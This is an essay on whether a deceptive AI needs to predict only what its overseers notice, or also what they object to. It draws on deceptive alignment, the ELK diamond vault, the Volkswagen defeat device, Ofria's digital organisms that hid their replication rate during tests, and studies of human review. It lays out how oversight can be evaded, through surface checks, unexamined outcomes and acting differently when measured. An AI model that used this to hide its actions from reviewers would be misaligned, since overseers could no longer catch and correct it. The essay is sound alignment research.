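# Predicting What Humans Would Notice and Predicting What They Would Object To

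## What people notice and what they object to

An AI system's overseers are the people who review what it does and can correct, penalise or stop it. They can respond only to what they notice, and they object to only some of that. An AI that acts to avoid correction could therefore use knowledge of what its overseers would notice and of what they would object to if they noticed it. A well-known argument about deceptive AI depends on whether knowing what they would notice is enough to avoid correction without also knowing what they would object to.

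A small firm might have an AI assistant keep its books. The assistant enters invoices, pays suppliers and draws up a statement every month. A reviewer then compares the total of payments in the ledger with the total that left the bank account. If they match, she signs without opening any of the individual payments.

In March the assistant pays one supplier's invoice twice, $1,800 each time. Both payments leave the bank and appear in the ledger, so the totals match and she signs. If anyone had shown her the two payments, she would have called the supplier within minutes.

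Here, an overseer *notices* a fact about what the AI did or caused when they become aware of it, and *objects* when they judge a noticed fact unacceptable. The reviewer didn't object to the second payment because she never noticed it, though she is the sort of person who would have objected. A reviewer's signature doesn't show whether she missed something or saw it and didn't mind. An AI's *detection model* is whatever in it predicts what overseers would notice, including where they look and what they infer. Its *objection model* is whatever predicts what they would find unacceptable once aware of it. Neither has to be a separate part that an engineer could point to. An AI might even have only a *verdict predictor*, which estimates whether approval or a penalty will follow without representing noticing and objecting separately.

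Her comparison of totals is a *surface check*. It tests an easily seen feature of the result but not what people take that feature to indicate, which is that the assistant paid the right people the right amounts. Current systems make plenty of errors that such a check would miss. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave six language models bundles of synthetic business documents and asked for journal entries, each citing its supporting documents, and a final balance sheet. On a smaller set of records kept for closer tests, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents, an error that a reviewer who only adds up amounts would miss. Prompting the models to cite carefully lowered that rate by only 1.4 percentage points.

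She would be more likely to catch another fault in the same experiment, because adding up the entries exposes it. Four of the six models often reported a balance sheet that did not follow from their own entries. When the researchers ran the entries through a proper ledger, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 26 to 41 points. Tumpati and colleagues attribute the wrong citations to difficulty picking out the right document, so the experiment is evidence about which errors a check on totals misses, but it gives no evidence that a model would exploit that gap.

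### From event to penalty

Five steps lie between the double payment and any consequence for the assistant. The fact has to be available, and it is, since the bank lists both payments. Someone has to attend to it, which doesn't happen, because the reviewer never opens the list. If she did, she would still have to recognise that these were two payments for one invoice and not two orders from a regular supplier. She would then have to judge the double payment unacceptable, and finally act on that judgement, for example by correcting the assistant or taking it off the job. Noticing covers the steps up to and including recognition, and objecting is the judgement that follows.

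The role of recognition in noticing errors is easy to underrate. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on ordinary business software, includes a case in which an agent checks its own bookkeeping. The agent was supposed to create a company as a customer, but it also filled in a contact person's name, so the software created a personal customer instead. Much later, the agent opened the balance report, found "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" beside the expected $55,000, and took this as confirmation. It saw the wrong record but didn't recognise it as wrong, though the label gave little indication of the error.

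Other fields divide the process from noticing to objecting differently. In the sociology of law, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat's *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* describes three transformations of an injury. People perceive the injury (naming), hold it as a grievance against someone (blaming) and take it up as a dispute (claiming). The process can end at any of these points. The paper also describes the stages as unstable and reactive, which is a good reason not to treat any such list as a mechanical sequence.

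*Empowering bystanders* applies psychologists' bystander intervention model to bullying in universities. A bystander has to notice the event, interpret it as a real problem, take responsibility, decide how to help, and then help. Someone who fails at either of the first two steps never gets as far as considering responsibility. The responsibility step is also useful for thinking about reviews shared by several overseers. Each may assume that another will deal with the problem, so that nobody acts on an objection they all hold.

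*How Are Bystanders Involved in Cyberbullying* cites studies in which 68% of people notice cyberbullying when it occurs and 10% directly intervene. If everyone who intervened had noticed first, only about 15% of those who noticed intervened. This figure doesn't carry over to paid reviewers, because their situation differs from that of online bystanders. We also can't tell from the two percentages which of two different failures occurred: those who noticed but didn't intervene may have seen nothing wrong, or they may have seen a problem and left it to someone else.

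### The product, and what it leaves open

Put as probabilities, the steps give a simple product:

**chance of a penalty = chance of noticing × chance of objecting once noticed × chance of acting on the objection**

Where overseers reliably act on their objections, the last factor is close to one, so the formula can omit it. Accounting has a similar formula. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng) reports that DeAngelo (1981) defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. That definition has no term for objecting because a breach already counts as wrong before the auditor finds it. An AI's overseers often have no settled list of what counts as wrong, so they have to judge what they find.

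The second factor is the chance that the reviewer objects *given that* she has noticed, which differs from how much she dislikes double payments in general. Even if she would certainly object, she will never cause the assistant any trouble if her chance of noticing is zero, because the product of the two factors is then zero.

With the conditions written in, the formula is an ordinary rule of probability and holds for any reviewer. It doesn't imply that noticing and objecting are independent, or that an AI could learn to predict one without knowing about the other. For example, a reviewer who once lost money to a double payment may start opening payments, so her objection to double payments makes her more likely to notice one. The formula also leaves out false alarms, where an overseer penalises an AI for something it didn't do.

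The bookkeeping case fills all four combinations of noticed or not and objectionable or not:

| | Objectionable to the reviewer | Not objectionable to her |
|---|---|---|
| **Noticed** | The ledger contains a $600 payment that never left the bank. The totals differ and she sends the statement back. | The totals differ by $240 that the bank statement marks as pending. She sees why and signs. |
| **Not noticed** | The assistant pays one invoice twice. The totals match and she signs. | The assistant files train tickets under "travel" in one month and "transport" in the next. The totals match and she signs. |

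Only the $600 entry brings a penalty. The double payment is an *unexamined outcome*, an effect of the AI's action that no overseer ever looks at. An assistant with only a detection model could escape penalties by never letting the totals differ, but it would also hold back the harmless $240 payment at the end of the month. How much it loses by not knowing her objections changes again once it can't be sure what she will notice. An assistant with only an objection model, which avoided everything the model flagged, would avoid the double payment too, as a decent bookkeeper would.

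### Objections on the spot and on reflection

So far "objecting" has covered both the reviewer's immediate reaction and her judgement after she learns more, and the two can differ. She may object when she sees a whole year's insurance premium go out in March, then withdraw the objection when someone explains that the insurer gives a discount for paying in advance. Or she may let a $300 monthly software charge pass, then object when a colleague mentions that nobody has opened the program since last summer.

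*Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay on the risks of building AI systems that model people, distinguishes what humans want upon reflection from ways of finding that out, such as checking whether they approve of something or whether it looks good to them given limited information and time. In its example, an AI designs a city's transit system and supplies arguments and metrics to support the design. If the AI used a model of human approval, then approval from human judges is weaker evidence that the trains will run well. The essay compares this to a student who prepares by studying past tests, which raises the score but makes it a worse measure of whether the student knows the material.

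An AI trying to avoid a penalty usually needs to predict the reviewer's immediate objections, because that is when she decides whether to sign off. Her objections on reflection matter when someone may reopen the decision later. A model of her objections that is good enough for evasion might therefore be rather shallow, a list of what she objects to in routine reviews. To predict what she would object to after learning all the facts, an AI would need something much closer to an understanding of what she values.

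### From deception to knowledge of values

An AI that must deceive people has a reason to learn what they value, because it has to appear to serve those values. A successful deceiver would therefore have much of the knowledge that a trustworthy system needs.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known basis for it. The paper considers trained systems that themselves search for outputs that score well on some internal goal, which may differ from the objective that training selects for. The paper calls it *deceptive alignment* when such a system performs well on the training objective to keep training from modifying the system. One condition is that the system can model the fact that training selects it for a particular objective, and "must have some model of what that objective is". The other two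 are that its goal extends across training updates and that it expects the threat of modification to end.

Their toy example has an agent on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B. It makes five runs, and training can change it only after the first and second runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training replaces its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs and to B afterwards, it reaches B three times. The agent can follow the second plan only because it knows that training rewards reaching A.

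But on the grid, corner A is both what the trainers want and what they check. For the bookkeeper, the two differ. The assistant can keep her content by knowing that she compares totals, without knowing how she feels about double payments. This still meets Hubinger and colleagues' condition, which requires a model of whatever training selects for, because a review that consists of comparing totals selects for matching totals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a similar gap in the regulation of car emissions, where the US government believed it was rewarding lower emissions but was rewarding a pass in an emissions test. If a detection model is enough for deception, the deceiver has less reason to learn human values. How much less depends on how much of the review resembles comparing totals.

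Even at its strongest, the argument shows only that an AI would know what people object to, not that it would care. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system that has *internalised* the training objective, and so pursues it, from one that merely *models* it as a fact about its surroundings. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the example of sociopaths, who have moral awareness but do not always act morally, and concludes that better understanding of human values would not by itself solve deceptive alignment. An AI could use an accurate model of people's objections to spare its reviewer trouble, or just as easily to work out which payments to hide from her.

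There are three views on how the two models depend on each other. The first is that predicting what people notice is enough, because an AI that can tell which of its effects nobody will examine doesn't need to know what anyone would think of them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) summarises relevant formal work by Lang and colleagues (2024) on partial observation, where overseers judge from evidence that leaves out part of what happened. The second view is that people look out for what they mind, so nobody could predict their attention well without learning a good deal about their objections. The third is that a capable AI learns both models anyway, because its training material is full of people noticing things and objecting to them. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* observes that current systems have to grasp concepts such as honesty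 very early in training. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* doubts that developers could keep information about humans from an AI even if they tried, because the things people make already reveal something of how they reason.

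## The view that predicting what is noticed is enough

The clearest case for relying on a detection model alone comes from a thought experiment about a diamond in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI alignment. The paper is about how to make a trained model report facts that it has worked out but that nobody can see on camera, not about what a deceiver needs to know. But it describes a system that gives people exactly the answers they would have reached themselves, and that system needs no information about why anyone wants the diamond.

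### The diamond vault

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate, so they train an AI to do it. The core of this AI is a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault could take, then predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, the owners train another model to predict those ratings, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted video would be rated well.

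A person can follow some of these action sequences from start to finish, but many are far too long and intricate. One of these long sequences may end with a diamond on the pedestal because the vault kept a thief out. Another may end with the same picture because a fake has replaced the real diamond, or because something has interfered with the camera. People give both sequences similar ratings because the videos look alike.

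The predictor's computation must reflect the tampering somewhere, because otherwise it couldn't have predicted what a camera shows once it stops showing the room. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The owners can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, for example where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They have to hope it also answers honestly in cases nobody can follow.

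Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables in which an arrow points from one variable to another that depends on it. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The human's net has a coarser variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

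A *direct translator* computes the human's variable from the predictor's variables. It searches the points in space for the diamond and outputs the matching value. A *human simulator* ignores nearly everything the predictor has computed. It runs the human's own inference on only the video and the list of actions, and outputs whatever the human would have concluded.

Write *s* for the predictor's full picture of the situation, *v* for the video, *a* for the actions and *Q* for the question. Then:

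**direct translator's answer = T(Q, s)**

**human simulator's answer = H(Q, v, a)**

T and H agree on the training cases, because people can tell from the video and the actions what happened in those cases. The training data therefore don't favour the translator over the simulator. If people get a few of the training answers wrong, the data favour the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

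The two come apart when different situations produce the same video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, written after a contest for solutions to the problem, compare a world where the diamond is safe with one where a thief has taken it and hacked the camera:

| | Diamond safe | Diamond stolen, camera hacked |
|---|---|---|
| **The camera shows** | Diamond on the pedestal | Diamond on the pedestal |
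| **Direct translator: "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"** | Yes | No |
| **Human simulator: the same question** | Yes | Yes |

### What the human simulator has to contain

A human simulator needs a good deal of knowledge about people. It has to reproduce how they infer an object's location from pixels, which signs of interference would make them suspicious, and which possibilities occur to them at all. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the last point with a variation in which one person operates the vault and tries to fool another. Suppose there are a hundred software vulnerabilities that somebody could think of. The operator builds her plan around number 9. The observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that all is well. A simulator of that observer would also have to fail to think of number 9.

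A human simulator is a detection model in the full sense. Alignment Research Center researchers reason that it presumably contains a description of the human's model of the world, since it performs inference in that model. Several contestants wanted to use this description to identify simulators, for instance by testing whether a reporter's internal states help another model predict human behaviour. The organisers replied that the description might be too scrambled for such a test to find.

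H does not include the reasons the diamond matters. The step from "a diamond-shaped object is visible on the pedestal" to "the diamond is on the pedestal" is the same whether the owners want to sell the diamond or inherited it from a grandmother, and it would be the same for a paving stone.

In another example from the contest, a robber puts a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes a second to go up on his first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up entirely between two frames. For the first nine attempts, a human simulator answers that the diamond isn't in the room. For the tenth, it answers that the diamond is there, because the camera no longer catches the screen going up. The diamond has been stolen every time, and the owners want it back just as much on the tenth attempt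 as on the first.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave values out. They list the complexity and incoherence of human values first among the problems they are not addressing, and they ask about plain facts, such as whether a camera is showing what is in front of it. If they can describe the whole gap between what happened and what people would conclude without mentioning values, it is hard to see why a system would need to represent values to predict that gap.

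They also give reasons to think that training could settle on a human simulator, and these support the view that a detection model may be easy to get. One reason is size. A simulator must include the human's entire picture of the world, which is large but doesn't grow as the AI becomes more capable. A translator has to connect human concepts to the AI's own, and it may get longer as the AI's picture becomes more detailed and unfamiliar, so at some point the simulator may be simpler.

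The other reason is that a system can sometimes predict what people will notice before it can predict what will happen. Suppose a robber first tampers with the camera so that it always shows the diamond as safe, and will go through with the theft only if he can do it undetected. Once he has tampered with the camera, the owners are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but he may or may not steal it. If training rewards quick answers, a reporter could stop computing at that point and answer that the diamond is safe.

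These arguments show only what could happen. That is enough for Christiano and colleagues, who reject a training strategy as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely. But they also point out that a translator may be able to look up an answer that a simulator would have to work out from scratch, because the predictor has already done its own inference.

### The question comes from someone who cares

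An obvious reply is that the owners ask the reporter about the diamond, rather than the dust on the pedestal, because they want to keep the diamond. Their concern determines the question before the simulator computes anything. Christiano and colleagues also rely on such a concern. To show that a training strategy fails, they require a case in which the model "hid something that matters", and they use informal criteria to decide what matters.

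Their examples of where to draw the line depend more on what people understand than on what they want. Suppose that Alice asks Bob for a random number and tiny machines in his neurons make him answer seven. A reporter may put that down to chance, because people have no model of why someone picks seven. But if she asks him for the capital of France, and a machine in a hollowed-out part of his brain produces the word "Paris", it would be plainly wrong to report that he learned it at school, because people do have a model of how the answer came about, and that model is false. What people want matters earlier, when they decide to care about Bob's brain at all.

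The reply is right about the set-up as a whole, but it doesn't show that the reporter itself represents the concern. A court interpreter can translate a question about a missing car without knowing why the lawyer is asking it, and a human simulator can likewise answer a question about the diamond without representing the reason for asking.

This argument applies more strongly to an AI that nobody has given a question to answer. A bookkeeping assistant trying to hide a double payment would have to predict whether the reviewer will compare totals or open individual payments, which depends partly on what she worries about. But the assistant might need to know only that she has compared totals every month for two years. It could rely on that pattern without knowing the reason for it, as long as she keeps doing it.

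The vault's reporter has no objection model, but the search procedure chooses actions using a model trained on human ratings. That model is a verdict predictor, since it goes straight from a video to a rating. It may be very simple, rating a video good if the diamond is visible and bad if the pedestal is empty, but without it the search would have no basis for choosing a video with a diamond over one without. The thought experiment therefore supports the claim that a system can predict what people will conclude without modelling what they object to. It doesn't give an example of a whole system that steers towards acceptable-looking results while representing nothing about what people accept.

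### Surface checks

Many reviewers check only the surface of the work. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) describes how academic peer reviewers have taken clear prose as a sign of clear thought and thorough description as a sign of thorough method. Kostakos argues that this did no harm while writing well was hard. Now anyone can get competent academic prose on demand, so it no longer separates good work from bad, and he proposes that reviewers should mostly ignore the writing.

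His paper is an argument and doesn't measure how often polish sways reviewers, but the condition it points to applies generally. A surface check works as long as faking the feature takes more effort than doing the work it stands for. Once faking takes less effort, anyone who wants to pass only needs to know which feature reviewers respond to. For example, an author who knows that reviewers like tidy prose doesn't need to know what they would think of a missing control group.

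Even that much knowledge is unnecessary when an automatic process fits the work to the check. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve computer programs by copying them with random changes and keeping the ones that score best. One account concerns GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs this way. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that measured whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

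Anyone who had looked at the output would have objected immediately. But GenProg had no model of the people who wrote the tests, what they looked at or what they would have thought. It tried variations until one passed a fixed set of tests.

Another of the accounts shows that such a result can fail as soon as an expert looks at it. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the composition of the ground from the echoes of controlled explosions, scoring candidates only by a standard criterion in geology. Some scored very well, but an expert who looked at the layouts found chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks. The expert said that nobody with the smallest experience of seismic data could take them for a solution.

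Number theory has a surface check that behaves in the same way, and the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses it as an analogy for a camera that someone has tampered with. The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime. It picks a random number *a* smaller than *n* and passes *n* if

**aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n.**

Every prime passes. Most composite numbers fail for some choice of *a*, so trying a few choices exposes them. But a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17), which passes because subtracting one from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560.

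Suppose someone defines "prime" as passing the Fermat test and searches for a large number that passes it and also has some further property. If that property is rare among primes and common among composites, the search may well return a Carmichael number. In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to a camera that shows smiling people, a prime to people who are really happy, and a Carmichael number to a camera that has been tampered with. A planner that searches for actions leading to pictures of smiling people might end up tampering with the camera.

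The predictor behind such a planner may have no efficient way to tell the two apart, just as the Fermat test has none. In some sense it wouldn't know that it was predicting the results of tampering, so it couldn't report the tampering even if it were honest. Alignment Research Center researchers call this an extremely weird situation. The post's author knows of no clear mathematical example in which two distinct mechanisms lead to the same result and no efficient method separates them. Carmichael numbers don't qualify, because better primality tests catch them. Still, he thinks there is only about a 20% chance that a true theorem rules the situation out for tampered sensors.

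This evidence about surface checks supports the view by confirming that a system can pass a fixed check without an objection model. But GenProg had no detection model either, and neither would a planner that couldn't distinguish tampering from success. GenProg's search made a detection model unnecessary by discarding everything that failed the check.

### Unexamined outcomes

When no overseer ever looks at an outcome, the work doesn't have to pass even a surface check. Suppose the bookkeeping assistant pays every invoice on the last day the contract allows. One supplier, a joiner who works alone, waits sixty days for his $2,300 each time and has to borrow to cover his rent. The reviewer knows him and would be unhappy to hear of it, but she never sees payment dates. The assistant hasn't concealed anything from her. It could cause this harm simply by being indifferent to the joiner, without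 knowing what she looks at or what she thinks of late payment.

Training can produce this indifference without anyone intending it. Suppose the assistant's choices affect both *x*, the results that somebody examines, and *y*, which nobody examines, but the reward depends only on *x*. Two ways of working that give the same *x* then earn the same reward, whatever they do to *y*. Training even favours a way of working that slightly improves *x* and makes *y* much worse. A firm that scores its assistant on how soon the monthly statement is ready might get one that leaves suppliers' queries unanswered.

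This kind of harm can occur without either model, so it doesn't depend on how the argument between them is settled. A detection model starts to matter when a system can gain by moving a harmful effect from a place where people look to one where they don't, because doing that deliberately requires predicting where people look. If the system can predict with certainty that nobody will ever see payment dates, it has no chance of being penalized over them, whatever the reviewer would think. The view that predicting what people notice is enough looks strongest in such cases, and how widely it applies depends on how much work nobody examines.

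In software, that amount seems to be growing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the engineers' output within a year. The study used records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before the company adopts them. Over that time, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost none to about 90%. By the end, the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the pool of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

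The review figures changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **any human review** | 89% | 68% |
| **a comment written by a human reviewer** | about 39% | about 21% |
| **approval by a human without comment** | about 50% | about 50% |
| **an automated AI review** | about 19% | about 84% |

By the end of the study, roughly a third of the changes had no review from a colleague, and about half had an approval with no written comment. The typical reviewer still commented on around three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment doubled. He and colleagues conclude that reviewers handled most of the added load by approving changes without comment.

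A silent approval might follow a careful reading or no reading at all, so the share of changes that people examined could lie anywhere between about a fifth and two thirds. It could also be higher, because the figures don't count the developer who submitted the change, who may have read what the AI wrote. People examined a smaller share because there were more changes overall, not because reviewers neglected the AI's work in particular. When He and colleagues compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, and allowed for size, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments.

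The company didn't obviously suffer for it. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo stayed flat or fell slightly, though He and colleagues stress that this measure misses slower kinds of damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. Other firms may review more, since this one was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what its engineers could spend on it. Nothing in the study suggests that the AI tools were exploiting the gaps. But the figures do establish that a system in this position wouldn't need a refined model of human attention to find work that nobody reads.

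### Digital organisms that stopped replicating

Behaving differently when observed looks much more like deception than passing a check by luck or indifference does. Both can happen without any understanding of what the observer objects to.

The starkest case comes from a collection of accounts by Lehman and colleagues. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, evolve when mutations are frequent. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster, so they replicated faster. Ofria wanted to study how they became robust against harmful mutations, and faster replication would have made the results harder to interpret. He therefore set the system to pause at every mutation and measure how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system eliminated it.

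For a while replication rates stayed level, as he had planned. Then they began to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They therefore appeared not to replicate in the test, but replicated faster than their parents in the main environment, where the inputs varied.

The organisms contained a response to particular inputs, which happened to indicate that a measurement was under way. This could be called an extremely small detection model. The organisms contained no information about Ofria or his reason for wanting replication rates to stay level, which only he knew. Selection connected their response to his aim, because every faster mutant that replicated normally in the test was eliminated, while those that stopped replicating during it survived.

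### Animals that take food unseen

Animals do something similar with food, although it is harder to say what they represent. In *Dogs steal in the dark* (2013), Juliane Kaminski, Andrea Pitsch and Michael Tomasello had a person forbid a dog to take a piece of food and then stay in the room, and they varied which parts of the room were lit. The dogs took more food in the dark. Light on the food made them take less, while light on the person had no such effect.

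Kaminski and colleagues tested whether dogs had simply learned to avoid lit food, and found that dogs left alone went to lit food faster. They cautiously suggest that the dogs took into account whether the person could see the food. A sceptic can still propose that the dogs followed a rule with two conditions, such as avoiding lit food when a person is around, which doesn't require them to consider what anyone sees.

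Jonathan Flombaum and Laurie Santos, in *Rhesus monkeys attribute perceptions to others* (2005), let free-ranging monkeys choose between two people, each with a grape beside them. One person could see their grape and the other couldn't, for example because they had turned away. The monkeys tended to go for the grape beside the person who couldn't see it. Brian Hare and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), had a subordinate chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for two pieces of food, one in the open and one behind a barrier that hid it from the dominant. Subordinates got more of the food that only they could see.

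Hare and colleagues take this as evidence that chimpanzees know what others see. Daniel Povinelli has long argued that such results can't distinguish an animal that thinks about seeing from one that has learned how others behave after facing a piece of food. This matters less for evasion than for comparative psychology, since either kind of knowledge would predict the rival's response. The more awkward question is whether the animals lack an objection model. The dog has just heard a person tell it no, and the subordinate chimpanzee presumably expects trouble if the dominant sees it take the food. Each has at least a rule that taking this food in view of that individual ends badly. The dog needs no idea of why the person forbade the food, so these experiments are evidence that a very simple objection model can be enough, not that an animal can do without one.

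### The software that recognised the test

Who knew what in the Volkswagen case is well documented. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of selling diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

The software represented the conditions of the test and what the engine should do under them. It had no information about lungs, smog or the law. It could work as a detection model without an objection model because the people who wrote it knew the rule. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and admitted that employees had turned to the software because they couldn't design a diesel engine that would meet the US limits and also sell. They understood what regulators would object to, used that to decide what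 to hide, and put into the car only what it needed to hide it.

In each of these cases, the information about what to hide came from outside the system, so the system did not have to work out which of its effects somebody would mind. The information came from Volkswagen's engineers for the software, from the elimination of fast mutants for the organisms, from a spoken command for the dogs, and from the owners' question in the diamond vault. An AI could get the same information from training, if penalties had fallen on one kind of result often enough. It could then do without a general understanding of what people object to, because a narrow set of their objections would already be built into its behaviour.

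### When the overseers look somewhere else

Such an arrangement works as long as the overseers keep checking the same thing in the same place. Volkswagen's software got its cars through the official test for years. It failed when researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, put measuring equipment into cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The software had not changed and could still recognise the official test, but the researchers were not running that test.

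When Ofria found out about the fixed inputs, he replaced them with random ones drawn from the same distribution as in the main environment, so that organisms could no longer tell the test from the main environment. That helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time, at random. In an example from Lehman and colleagues, an organism that does a task half the time has a 50% chance of getting through the test without revealing its speed, and it then benefits from the task in the main environment. These organisms no longer had even their predecessors' tiny model for detecting the test. Performing the tasks at random worked just as well, because the test measured each mutant only once.

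Finally, Ofria stopped relying on the separate test. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the main environment and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This worked because organisms could no longer escape elimination by replicating slowly in the test and quickly in the main environment.

Ofria could record every replication in his world, but few overseers can do the same. The owners of the diamond have only a camera. Christiano and colleagues consider adding more cameras, perhaps with some watching others, and having more attentive people watch the footage. They think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, partly because it may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system and partly because needing ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is dangerous. Alignment Research Center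 researchers later added that repeatedly improving the measurements could produce systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically.

A defender of the view can build on that worry by arguing that a capable AI, unlike Volkswagen's software, wouldn't be stuck with one fixed response. When the overseers began to look somewhere new, it would update its detection model and carry on. This is plausible where the AI can watch the change happen and gets further chances afterwards. Ofria's organisms got such chances through selection, which eliminated a great many mutants. But an AI whose overseers may shut it down the first time they catch it would have to predict the new check before encountering it.

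A record of past checks is of limited help in predicting the next one. Ofria's final check looked nothing like his earlier ones. He had gone from fixed inputs to random inputs to lines of descent, always aiming to keep replication rates from rising. Somebody who knew that aim could have guessed that he would eventually measure replication in the main environment, which would have been much harder to guess from his earlier checks alone.

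## The view that noticing depends on what people object to

According to the second view, what was true of Ofria holds for overseers in general: their concerns are a better guide to where they will look next than their past checks are. The argument has three steps:

1. People look for what worries them.
2. What they look for affects what they notice.
3. So predicting what they will notice requires knowing what worries them.

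If this is right, a successful deceiver would have to learn a good deal about what people value after all.

The bookkeeping reviewer compares totals because a mismatch could mean money has gone missing. Suppose that in April a friend tells her about an employee who kept approving invoices from his brother-in-law's company. That week she opens the list of suppliers and looks for names she doesn't recognise. An assistant that knew only her two years of comparing totals would have no reason to expect this, but it might have expected it if it had also known how much she hates favouritism and seen the friend's message.

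### Auditors and people who have been harmed

Auditors can't check everything, so they first decide how large an error would have to be to matter to investors and lenders, and that determines how closely they look. Under the international auditing standard ISA 320, a misstatement is *material* if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. The standard mentions 5% of pre-tax profit as a possible threshold for a manufacturer. If the manufacturer earns $2 million before tax, the threshold is $100,000, and the auditors would plan their tests to catch errors that add up to that much.

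A system could predict a threshold like this by calculating 5% of profit, without knowing anything about investors. But in its 1999 Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99, the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned against relying on a percentage alone. A much smaller error can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit or conceals an unlawful transaction. To predict that an auditor will follow up a $9,000 payment because it looks like a bribe, a system needs to know that the people who read accounts care about bribes.

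People harmed by an outcome may also go looking for its cause, even if reviewing the work isn't their job. The joiner whom the assistant pays late knows the date of every payment. If he rings the reviewer to complain, she will look at payment dates for the first time.

This happened on a much larger scale with Horizon, accounting software that the British Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. Horizon reported shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches. Alan Bates, who lost his branch in Wales in 2003 after disputing such shortfalls, spent years bringing others like him together. In 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. The people the software had hurt kept asking how it worked, but it took them well over a decade to get that ruling. People who are harmed have a reason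 to look, but that doesn't get them access to the records. When the harm is small, such as an overcharge of four cents a month, people may never look.

To predict this kind of noticing, an AI would need to know who will feel an effect and whether they will mind it. It would therefore need to know what those people object to, even though they are not the overseers.

### What people look for and what they see

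The second step of the argument, from looking to noticing, has the strongest experimental support. Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, showed observers a 75-second video of two teams of three, one in white shirts and one in black, passing basketballs. Each observer counted one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, either a woman with an open umbrella or a person in a gorilla costume walked through the game, in view for five seconds. Of the 192 observers in the analysis, 46% didn't notice the woman or the gorilla. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else.

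The gorilla costume was black. Among observers counting the black team's passes, 58% noticed the gorilla, compared with 27% of those counting the white team's. The woman with the umbrella wore pale colours unlike either team's, and observers were about as likely to notice her whichever team they watched. Simons and Chabris conclude that people are more likely to notice an unexpected event if it resembles what they are attending to, though the researchers allow that what matters may instead be how little the event resembles what people are ignoring.

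A person's *attentional set* is the features or kinds of thing they are currently looking for. In *Setting sights higher*, Most (2013) found that people can set their attention for a category of meaning, not just for a visual feature such as colour, and that this affects which unexpected objects they notice. A reviewer could therefore be set to notice "payments to relatives", even though these have no particular look on the page.

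A larger study, published in 2025, found a stronger effect of colour. In one of the five experiments in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, people counted how often black or white squares bounced off the edges of a rectangle while an extra shape crossed the screen for five seconds. About 29% missed the shape when it was the colour of the squares they were counting, compared with about 87% when it was the colour of the squares they were ignoring.

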